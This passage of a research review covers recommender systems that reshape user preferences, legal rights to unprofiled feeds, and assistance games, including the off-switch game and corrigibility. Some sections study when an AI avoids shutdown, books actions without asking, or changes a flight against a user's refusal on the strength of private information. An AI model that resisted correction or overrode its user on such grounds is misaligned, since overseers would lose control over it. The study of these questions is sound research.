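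Other preferences look stable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people reread their descriptions of how an AI should behave, written about 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. Seeing their own words may have encouraged them to agree. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research finding that making a choice changes people's preferences most often when those preferences are weak or uncertain. It may therefore be easier for a feed to give Joan a taste for gossip than to change her view of honesty.

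None of these studies tests whether a recommender that plans ahead moves real people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. That part of the case still depends on theory and simulation.

### Which preferences should count?

If Joan's taste can change, a designer who wants to serve her has to decide which Joan to serve. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues sets out this problem formally. A standard Markov decision process, the usual model of step-by-step decisions, has states s, actions a, probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function R(s, a, s′). The paper's version, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. An action now changes both the world and the person:

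T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which can also score actions taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. Joan the cooking fan can therefore evaluate an evening on which she will be a gossip fan. If θ were added to the state s and a single reward function were used, the designer would still have to decide whose view that function represents.

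The paper compares eight answers.

| Objective | Preferences that score each action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that moment | Can reward shifts towards tastes that are easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial | Those the person had at the start | Can lock people into old preferences |
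| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving on that path, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, provided the system leaves their natural development unchanged | May permit little besides doing nothing |
| Myopic | Current ones, one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Requires a value judgement, and can still reward influence away from that set |
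| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

In Joan's example, gossip wins by 12 to 10 under the real-time objective. It wins by 18 to 10 under the final objective, because Joan, by then a gossip fan, looks back on both evenings and gives each a 9. Gossip would win under the final objective even with a single evening to plan. Carroll and colleagues compare reinforcement learning in recommenders to the real-time objective, and the training of chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers to the final objective. The second comparison may help to explain why chatbots flatter.

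Cooking scores higher under the initial objective, by 10 to 6. But if Joan had been a gossip fan when she started using the feed, it would have kept showing her gossip after she lost interest. The objective also doesn't prevent a system from influencing its user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition would persuade him to become a poet and to remain one.

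ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight objectives. Suppose a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him a believer. He currently scores seeing the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a believer, he would score seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, a system maximising the real-time objective would turn him into a believer, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than 10 + 10 + 10. ParetoUD forbids this because, by Bob's current scores, he would be worse off than if the system had done nothing. The same rule would stop a teacher from giving a pupil lessons he objects to now but will later be glad of.

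The examples are tiny, and the paper assumes that the designer knows every reward function and how each one arises. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. They doubt that any single objective will suit every case, but point out that people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

### Preferences about preferences

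Joan chooses every video she watches, even on the gossip plan, so a log of her choices would show no loss of autonomy. But she may have lost any say in which tastes she has. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) examines this problem using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires. A first-order desire is a spontaneous want, such as Joan's desire for gossip at midnight. A second-order desire is about which wants to have or act on, such as her wish to care less about gossip. On Brown's account, people are more authentic when they act on desires they endorse and when they understand themselves.

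The 2024 model can express such wishes only indirectly, and the paper suggests letting reward functions score changes in preferences too. A system would then need to learn those scores. Brown argues that clicks and watch time are poor evidence, since someone who spends twelve seconds on a video may have enjoyed it, hated it or stopped scrolling to listen to their spouse. Even a correct inference that Joan enjoys gossip would not show whether she wants to be someone who enjoys it.

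Other behaviour can be more informative than engagement. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their own screen time without being paid to. Setting a limit is behaviour that reveals a wish to restrict screen time. Brown's argument is therefore strongest against engagement signals, and a platform that let people set such limits would learn about wishes that clicks do not show.

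Asking people what they want, in surveys or in conversation, would give a recommender evidence about wishes that scrolling doesn't express, but the answers may not exist until the question is asked. Brown imagines a lawyer who took up law to please her parents and doesn't realise that she wants to paint until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in the job. Brown accepts Slovic's point that questions can create preferences, and sees this as part of how people work out who they are.

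Explanations would help people to interpret what recommenders show them. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian and bisexual themes. But people can draw the wrong conclusion. In one of Brown's invented cases, Farah, a progressive Muslim, is shown posts aimed at conservative Muslim women because of her London neighbourhood. She decides that she must be behaving like a conservative Muslim woman and cuts down contact with her conservative relatives. An explanation such as "Users like you watched this" would not have prevented the mistake, because she needed to know in what respect those users were like her. Engineers still struggle to give such specific explanations for the most complex recommenders.

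More control could also mean fewer discoveries, since House would probably never have asked for those playlists. Brown suggests that a system could show people which group's content they often engage with and let them choose whether to see more of it. They would still discover things they hadn't thought to ask for.

### Advice and education change preferences too

Teachers, doctors and friends all influence what people want, often on purpose. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools try to instil fairness and self-control, and that public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. If changing someone's preferences were wrong in itself, these efforts would be wrong too.

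Carroll and colleagues strengthen the objection with a second example. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores the same options at 100 and −100. These scores are identical to Bob's, yet many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy feed. No formula that uses only these scores can treat the two cases differently.

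Second-order preferences might separate Diana's case from Bob's. Diana may want to be someone who exercises, while Bob presumably doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. But once Bob believes the theories, he may be glad of his new convictions and want to keep them, so his approval afterwards proves little. Requiring approval beforehand could rule out good changes, because a pupil often can't judge a subject until he has learned some of it.

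How the influence works also matters. Brown draws on an account of manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's weaknesses for someone else's ends. A friend who recommends a gossip programme can tell Joan why she thinks Joan would like it, and Joan can disagree. The feed in the two-evening example shows Joan gossip because gossip fans engage more, and she would have good reason to object if she knew this. A test of openness allows most teaching and advice but counts against a feed that changes people to raise its score. The test is incomplete, since an honest trainer can still nag and a child may not follow the explanation.

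The objection therefore defeats a general ban on changing preferences, but it doesn't justify a recommender changing them without being asked and without explanation. Influence is easier to defend when the person has requested it, as with a tutor or a therapy chatbot, though even a clear request can conflict with a later one. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant, for the sake of her health, to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order a burger. If the assistant reminded her of the first request and then placed the order, it would leave the choice with her but give up the protection she had asked for.

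## Letting users set their own ranking

If influence is easier to defend when people have asked for it, a platform could let users decide how to rank their own feeds. Where platforms don't offer this control, people look for workarounds. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes users who like other posts so that the ones they dislike will appear less often, without knowing whether this works.

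### Steering with clicks

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead a person has to plan for this kind of steering to be worthwhile. The model builds on Kleinberg and colleagues' two selves. The reflective self decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and the impulsive self determines how long the engagement lasts. The algorithm maximises engagement. It has data on how each type of user behaves, and it infers a new user's type from which recommendations she accepts and refuses. She can therefore steer it only by refusing recommendations.

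One of Shirali's examples is a music service that someone opens at work. Suppose the listener is Joan, who wants calm music but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Each recommendation starts a run of songs that plays until she stops it. The numbers below are invented.

| | Value to Joan per recommendation | Songs played before she stops |
|---|---|---|
| Calm music | 5 | 5 |
| The singer | 4 | 10 |

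If Joan accepts everything, the service gets ten songs of listening from the singer and five from calm music, so it recommends the singer. Calm music is better for the service only if she turns the singer down more than half the time.

Refusing has a cost, because Joan gets nothing from a recommendation she turns down. Suppose that most listeners prefer the singer, so the service starts there and only a flat refusal shows that Joan is different. If she always accepts, n recommendations give her 4n. If she refuses the first one and gets calm music from then on, they give her 5(n − 1). The totals are equal at n = 5, so refusing is worthwhile only if she looks more than five recommendations ahead. In general, where r is the value of each kind of music to her, she needs

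horizon > r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

Shirali's users discount future rewards instead of counting a fixed number of recommendations, but the formula for the threshold is the same.

A user has to look further ahead when the options are closer in value. If the singer were worth 4.5, Joan would have to look ten recommendations ahead. A user who doesn't look far enough keeps accepting the singer, and her losses grow for as long as she listens, while a more patient user loses only at the start.

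If enough people wanted calm music at work and were willing to turn the singer down, the service would open with calm music and Joan would have an easier time. People whose wishes are unusual for the platform therefore have to do most of the steering.

A small explicit signal reduces the burden. Suppose the service adds a "not for me" button, and the effort of pressing it lowers Joan's payoff by 0.2. Listeners who prefer the singer have no reason to press it, so Joan can distinguish herself from them by pressing it and still accept the singer just under half the time. The first recommendation is then worth about 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 = 1.8 to her instead of nothing, and the threshold falls from 5 recommendations to 3.2. The button would not help if pressing it lowered her payoff by 2 or more.

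These results depend on the strong assumptions that Joan knows what each kind of music is worth to her and that the service knows how every type of user behaves. Her wishes are also fixed only for the session. She may be happy to hear the singer in the evening, so a service that treated her refusal as permanent would serve her badly.

Some people try to steer other users' feeds as well. For *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence what others saw. Readers on TikTok, for example, have organised to promote books by marginalised authors. In the paper's model, a recommender with limited data learns the majority's tastes and shows popular items to everyone, including a minority who would prefer something else. If enough of the majority engage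 with a niche item, the recommender learns the minority's tastes too. But if they engage with it too much, the recommender will misclassify them as members of the minority.

Fedorova and colleagues simulated such a campaign with data from Goodreads, a book-review site. They added niche books and authors to the records of 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed. A real campaign would struggle to recruit 80% of a mainstream audience. Its members would also engage more than they otherwise would, so a platform that profits from engagement would gain from their protest.

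### A legal right to a feed without profiling

A setting would spare people most of this planning, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to provide one. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain how their recommender systems rank content. If a platform has several ranking options, it must let users select one and change it at any time, using a control they can reach directly and easily from where the ranked content appears. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not use profiling (automated predictions about people from their personal data). A chronological feed can meet this requirement, but neither article requires it to be the default.

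In September 2025, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, arguing that it limited Facebook and Instagram users' autonomy by forcing them into profiled feeds. Both platforms already had an unprofiled option, but Fabbri (2026) reports in *Ineffective by design* that the group argued it was hard to find and lacked essential functions. The platforms also switched back to the profiled feed whenever a user started a new session or moved to another section.

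On 2 October, four weeks before a Dutch parliamentary election, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38. The court reasoned that someone who opens another section of an app has not decided to return to profiling, and that making people choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, notes that these were summary proceedings, in which Dutch courts give quick, provisional relief. The court gave Meta two weeks to make users' choices last and to make the option easier to reach, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, for non-compliance.

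Meta replied that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. The orders were suspended until the end of the year, and Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, though about 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

In its *Judgment of the multi-member civil chamber of 10 March 2026*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta was no longer contesting the breach of the DSA in that appeal, but CNA's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* reported that it would contest it in "full-scale" proceedings. The judges rejected the group's argument that a small downward arrow beside "For You" was too obscure a route to Instagram's other feeds, because they thought users would understand it. They did not consider the missing functions, because the group had attached no claim to them. The orders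 therefore leave Meta room to make the unprofiled feed less useful in ways unrelated to ranking.

Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (Bits of Freedom, 26 August 2026) reported that Meta now appeared to comply with all the orders, though the two sides were still discussing whether it had done so in time. The orders protect only users in the Netherlands, and Fabbri expects that Meta could bring back the version used elsewhere in the EU if it wins. As of July 2026, the European Commission had not officially interpreted what Article 27(3) requires of a platform's design.

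### Trials of other rankings

A right to switch feeds is worth more if the alternatives are good. In a 2023 experiment that Guess and colleagues ran with Meta, some Facebook and Instagram users went back to chronological feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that this had no measurable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. Companies have a commercial reason to avoid chronological feeds, since studies cited in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* found that engagement ranking retains more users.

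Stray and colleagues tested five other rankings on 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election, with a browser extension that changed what people saw on all three platforms:

- Two of the rankings moved posts up if a classifier rated them highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. One of these also moved insults and outrage down.
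- Another replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both sides to find valuable.
- The last inserted news from credible and ideologically varied sources.

Across all five, the index of hostility between the parties fell by about 0.03 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as it has grown every two and a half years in recent decades. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. These changes in active time are tiny, so a company could apparently adopt such a ranking without losing much of its users' time. However, users reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being did not change.

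The researchers chose the rankings and assigned them at random, so the trial cannot show which ranking people would have chosen. The slightly worse experiences are a reason to doubt that users would choose a ranking designed to reduce hostility. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and the researchers expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a system that lets users set the ranking objective. A language model labels each post for Schwartz's 19 values, users choose how much to promote or demote each value, and the system ranks posts by the weighted result. If Joan promoted caring and demoted dominance, her friend's soup recipe could rank above the stranger's insult, no matter how likely she was to reply to the insult.

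The researchers ran two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, on participants' own X feeds. In one, they took the weights from a questionnaire about values. In the other, participants adjusted the controls and watched the feed change. Participants then saw the re-ranked feed and X's own without labels and had to say which was which. They could tell the feeds apart, but less reliably when they had combined several values. Across 188 feeds, the two orders were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.06.

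These experiments show that the controls work, in the sense that people can see their own settings in the result. They do not show whether people would be happier with such a feed after a month, and they do not settle Epstein's concern that it would only echo personal tastes.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring satisfaction. It is a study of Bluesky, a social network where users can choose or write their own feed algorithms. The researchers observe that people can now describe a feed in ordinary language, but often overlook gaps and borderline cases. If Joan asked for cooking and no gossip, she might not have considered news of a famous chef's divorce. Their interview helps users find such cases and say what they want. The interview may have created some of the preferences it recorded, but participants significantly preferred the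 resulting feeds to those built from descriptions they had written unaided.

Joan might also change her mind later. *PILOT* (2025) compares three interfaces for controlling a feed, two of which accept requests in ordinary language. The design lets users see what the system has recorded about their preferences, pause or delete an entry, and return to an earlier version. At midnight Joan could ask for more gossip, then undo the request in the morning. The language model only helps her express the request and does not score posts.

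### Low use, defaults and the choice of options

These trials recruited their participants, so they do not show how many people would look for a control and use it unprompted. Fabbri leaves open whether users will use the control they are meant to have under the DSA. The Commission seems unsure too, since in August 2025 it invited bids for research into how often people switch to a feed that isn't based on profiling or adjust other settings.

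Low use would be hard to interpret, because assuming that people who never touch the settings are content with their feeds would again mean inferring their preferences from their behaviour. Before the Dutch ruling, someone who wanted an unprofiled feed had to select it every time she opened the app, and might well have given up. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, cite early audits that found limited implementation of the DSA's rules on user choice. The screen-time experiment that Brown cites suggests that many people will use a control if they are shown it and it works.

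The objection that defaults determine what everyone else sees is harder to answer. Gamba and colleagues describe research on robo-advisers, which manage people's investments automatically. Clients who had previously held only shares stayed with the platform's default of 50% in shares, and first-time users were the least likely to change it. If people leave a default alone when their savings are at stake, many will presumably do the same with the order of their posts. The Dutch orders change little for these users because they only make an existing choice last.

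According to ERR's *Eksperdid*, a recent settlement with American states requires Meta to apply a two-hour daily limit to under-18s by default and to offer them a feed without personalisation, which they have to select themselves. Given the evidence about defaults, the time limit will probably affect far more teenagers than the feed.

Making the unprofiled feed the default for everyone would reach people who never open the settings, but some of them would be worse off, since participants in Milli and colleagues' audit slightly preferred the ranker's selection overall.

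Even a chronological feed favours accounts that post often, because it puts the newest posts first. Any default favours some users' purposes over others'. For instance, some people want to avoid misinformation altogether, while others want to see what their relatives are reading so they can talk to them about it. This is a good reason to let users set the ranking, as long as they have more than two feeds to choose from.

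For now, companies decide how much choice users have. Gamba and colleagues describe how Google, citing security and performance, redesigned the rules for Chrome extensions in a way that weakened ad blockers without banning them. Extensions that re-rank feeds also depend on browser makers' rules. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer an option that isn't based on profiling, but it doesn't require them to accept a ranking written by a user or an outside developer. Bluesky accepts such rankings. On Facebook or X, Joan would need a desktop extension, which wouldn't change the feed on her phone.

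## Assistance games

The controls described so far require Joan to know what she wants and say so before the system can act on it. In an assistance game, the system starts helping while it is still unsure what she wants, and it learns from what she does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the game for two players, a human and a robot (which may be software). Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on.

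A hidden parameter θ describes what the human wants. At each step t, both players see the state of the world, s, and choose actions, a_H and a_R. They then receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) and see what the other did. The human knows θ, while the robot has only a prior, which gives each possible θ a probability before play begins. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected total

E[ Σ γ^t × R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) ]

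where γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

An assistance game is still automated optimisation, because the robot chooses whatever scores highest on average across the objectives it considers possible. But a refusal or correction changes its estimate of the objective, whereas in a feed ranked by engagement, a click just counts towards the score. The robot also doesn't adopt the human's reward as its own, so if it learns that someone likes coffee in the morning, it aims for that person to have coffee.

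The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

The term P(action | θ) is an assumption about how people choose, so the result that behaviour alone cannot identify preferences still applies to the game.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the update with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, and at first the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot expects her to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if θ is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. If she makes two staples, the robot concludes that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 on average, compared with 50 for 50 of each, so the robot makes staples.

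A person who knows that the robot is learning has a reason to teach it. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she likes staples slightly better. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. If she did that here, the robot would make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Counting the robot's output, the two choices are equally good when 92(1 − θ) = 51, or θ = 41/92 (about 0.45). When θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, she does best to make one of each. A robot that assumes she is just doing what she likes best will therefore misread her, and the paper warns designers to expect experienced users to behave this way.

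### Why deferring pays

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when a robot has a reason to let a person stop it. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the human always judges correctly. She allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting yields max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true on average:

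E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without her, which is to act if U is positive on average and otherwise switch itself off. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose Joan's assistant finds a cheap, non-refundable flight that leaves at six in the morning. From what it knows of her, the assistant estimates that booking the flight is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Booking without asking is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the assistant asks first and Joan judges correctly, she declines the flight when it would be worth −20, and the average rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8.

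Joan may be half asleep when the question arrives. Let e be her choice error, the probability that she accepts a flight that is bad for her or rejects one that is good. Asking then yields

8 × (1 − e) − 4 × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e is below 1/3. If the interruption lowers her payoff by 2, asking yields 6 − 12e, and the limit on e falls to 1/6.

| Joan's choice error | Booking without asking | Asking | Asking, if attention costs 2 |
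|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| 1/6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

In the bottom row, her answer is as random as a coin toss, so it gives the assistant no information. The off-switch paper compares such a person to lightning, which might also switch a robot off without indicating whether the robot was doing something wrong.

The table treats all mistakes as equally likely. The paper instead models a fallible human as noisily rational, so mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. The human allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β now means more mistakes. With β = 10, Joan would reject a good flight 27% of the time but accept a bad one only 12% of the time. Asking would yield about 5.4, so it would still be worthwhile if the interruption had no downside for her.

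Sometimes the robot should not defer to the person. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether something has gone wrong, so offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

By the same reasoning, an assistant defers less as it learns. If Joan's past answers raise the probability that she would like the flight to 0.95, booking without asking yields 8.5. Asking yields at most 7.5, which is 9.5 minus 2 for the interruption, so the assistant stops asking. Joan may want this from a helper who knows her well. But the assistant leaves the final choice to her only while her answer is worth more than the interruption. If she values deciding for herself, the calculation won't include this unless the designer adds it to the reward.

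A designer could keep the assistant asking by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot created the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Errors in the assistant's model

The argument for deferring depends on the assistant's probabilities being reasonable. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes cases in which a mistake in the programmed reward function removes the incentive to obey a shutdown command. In the flight example, suppose a programming error makes the assistant put the probability of a bad flight at 0.01 when it is really 0.2. The assistant then calculates that asking is worthwhile only if Joan errs less than about 2% of the time. If she errs 5% of the time,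 it books without asking, which yields 4 on average, while asking would have yielded 7.4.

The set of possible objectives can also be wrong. Suppose an assistant models prices and travel times but has no way to represent a fear of flying. If Joan turns down a cheap, fast flight, the assistant's best explanation is that she made a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds more generally that a robot obeys too little when its model lacks something the person cares about, and obeys more when its model has extra, irrelevant features. The paper therefore recommends erring towards a more complex model. A robot with extra features still achieved more than one that obeyed every order.

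The paper also proposes a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The paper proves that a robot that estimates preferences by maximum likelihood (choosing those that best explain the orders so far) should almost always obey a person's first order. If the robot calculates that it should disobey that order, its model is probably incomplete, and it should become more obedient.

This doesn't fully answer Carey, because the check is also software that a programmer can get wrong. Carey would prefer guarantees that depend on less, such as the correctness of one small, verified module. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach. It argues that no single reward function can meet all five standard criteria for an agent that accepts correction, across a class of environments where the agent can also tamper with its own reward. It instead ranks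 separate safety objectives above the task, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh them.

A person may be unable to correct a robot even when the robot has a correct model of the person's possible goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with toy blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds a third and the robot adds a fourth. The person wants either shape A, which needs both new blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top.

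Suppose she wants A, but the robot begins with a probability of only 0.2 for A. She puts her block at the side. Someone who wanted A would certainly do that, and someone who wanted B would do it half the time, since either order works. The robot's probability for A rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot's probability for A is still below one half, so it puts its block on top and completes B. If she starts on top instead, the robot infers that she wants B and puts its block at the side, which also completes B. Neither move gets her A, and the same is true whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below 1/3.

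Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes people choose their actions to show what they want. Starting on top would clearly signal B, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean A and adds its own block there. It can then build either shape, whatever its initial beliefs. The method needs a distinct signal for each goal, and the person must lose nothing by signalling. The results were computed, without human participants. Someone who wanted B but happened to start at the side would get A, which is why earlier researchers worried about robots that read too much into people's actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot is at least more responsive to what people do.

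### Unequal information

In the original off-switch game, the human knows exactly what the action is worth to her. Suppose instead that Joan's assistant learns of a likely airline strike and has no time to explain it. To Joan, changing her flight looks like a waste of money, so she would sensibly refuse. An assistant acting in her interest might change it without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) finds that when an AI has private information, the best joint strategy sometimes has the AI avoid shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational.

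In this model, more communication between the person and the AI never lowers the expected reward. But a limited channel can make the AI defer less, because it allows better joint strategies in which the AI defers only in some cases. A person could therefore get better outcomes from an assistant that tells them more and still have less control over it.

Private information on Joan's side has the opposite effect. If she knows that her sister is about to move the wedding, the assistant has an extra reason to ask, even if it understands her tastes perfectly. But it may not know which of them is better informed. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure an agent in an assistance game will shut down when it should. One is that the human never requests a shutdown unnecessarily. Another is that the agent knows what the human has observed, which won't be true of an assistant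 that sees only Joan's messages.

### Preferences that are not fixed

The original game also assumes that θ exists and stays the same. If Slovic is right, asking about the six o'clock flight may partly create the preference the assistant then records. Heitzig and Potham object that assistance games need a true utility function that a system can identify.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated games in which what the human wants, θ, may change every round. It gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for such games. Human and assistant together achieve at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward of the best fixed pair of strategies chosen in hindsight, minus a shortfall whose average per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds accumulate. The paper also proves that no efficient method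 can guarantee a larger fraction, assuming a standard conjecture about computation.

Preferences may change in this model, but not in response to the assistant, because the whole sequence is set before play begins. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a feed that gives Joan a taste for gossip, and there are proven fundamental limits to learning when preferences can react to the assistant. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, though not the preference behind it, so an assistant that booked Joan's flight would have to know how much she minded getting up at four.

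Another reply is to stop requiring that all options be ranked on a single scale. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats assistance as a signalling game, in which the person's choices are messages to the assistant, and argues for allowing preferences that leave some options unranked. This would accommodate the choice about emigrating that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, but it would leave an assistant without a best action in some cases where people most want help.

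The objection matters less for many everyday tasks. Someone halfway through assembling a wardrobe has a definite goal, and a helper can often work it out by watching.

### An assistant that builds houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, because the robot has to plan over every belief it might come to hold. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) exponentially reduced the computation by using the fact that the human already knows the goal. They also removed the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. Even so, the games in earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals.

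Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, studied a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house with an assistant's help in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Only the person can see a transparent blueprint of the house. Both gain a point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point each time either does so incorrectly.

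PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this task. Most early guesses about an unknown house are wrong and lose points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. In one attempted fix, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building. The shared reward removes that incentive because it counts the person's correct blocks as much as the assistant's.

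AssistanceZero uses a neural network to estimate which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses these estimates to simulate possible sequences of moves and pick the assistant's next one.

The assistant needs a simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight models of their behaviour. Models that assumed people build optimally, or optimally with random noise, predicted real moves badly and produced the worst assistants, which is evidence against relying on noisy rationality even in a task with a clear goal. The researchers chose a model that imitates the recorded moves and adds some planning.

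The paper compares AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's commercial ones. One predicted the builder's next moves and made them itself when its confidence was high, much as code-completion tools do. The other also learned to imitate an expert human helper. The table shows the results from simulated sessions.

| Assistant | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
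|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's moves | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then took part in a study. After a practice round, each built the same house four more times: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player. The order varied, and nobody knew which assistant they had. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

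Participants who built in Minecraft with the assistant were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. One correction could therefore undo many mistakes, but the assistant never asked permission, so people could control it only by undoing its work. This suits Minecraft, where a wrong block takes a moment to remove, but it would not suit booking a non-refundable flight.

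The study is evidence for automation when the goal is definite, the helper can infer much of it from a few moves, and errors are easy to reverse. It provides little evidence about finding out what people want in life, because the researchers gave every participant a blueprint. The comparison may also overstate AssistanceZero's advantage somewhat, since the imitation-trained assistant learned from only nine sessions of expert help. The researchers didn't test a version trained on people's ratings, as chatbots usually are, because single actions, such as a step to the left, are hard to rate.

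### Assistants that ask questions

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the approach could extend to chatbots. Messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the score would depend on completing the task, the assistant would benefit from asking about ambiguous requests and benefit less from merely appearing successful. A programming assistant could be scored on tests that the user never sees, which would give it a reason to look for bugs the user would miss.

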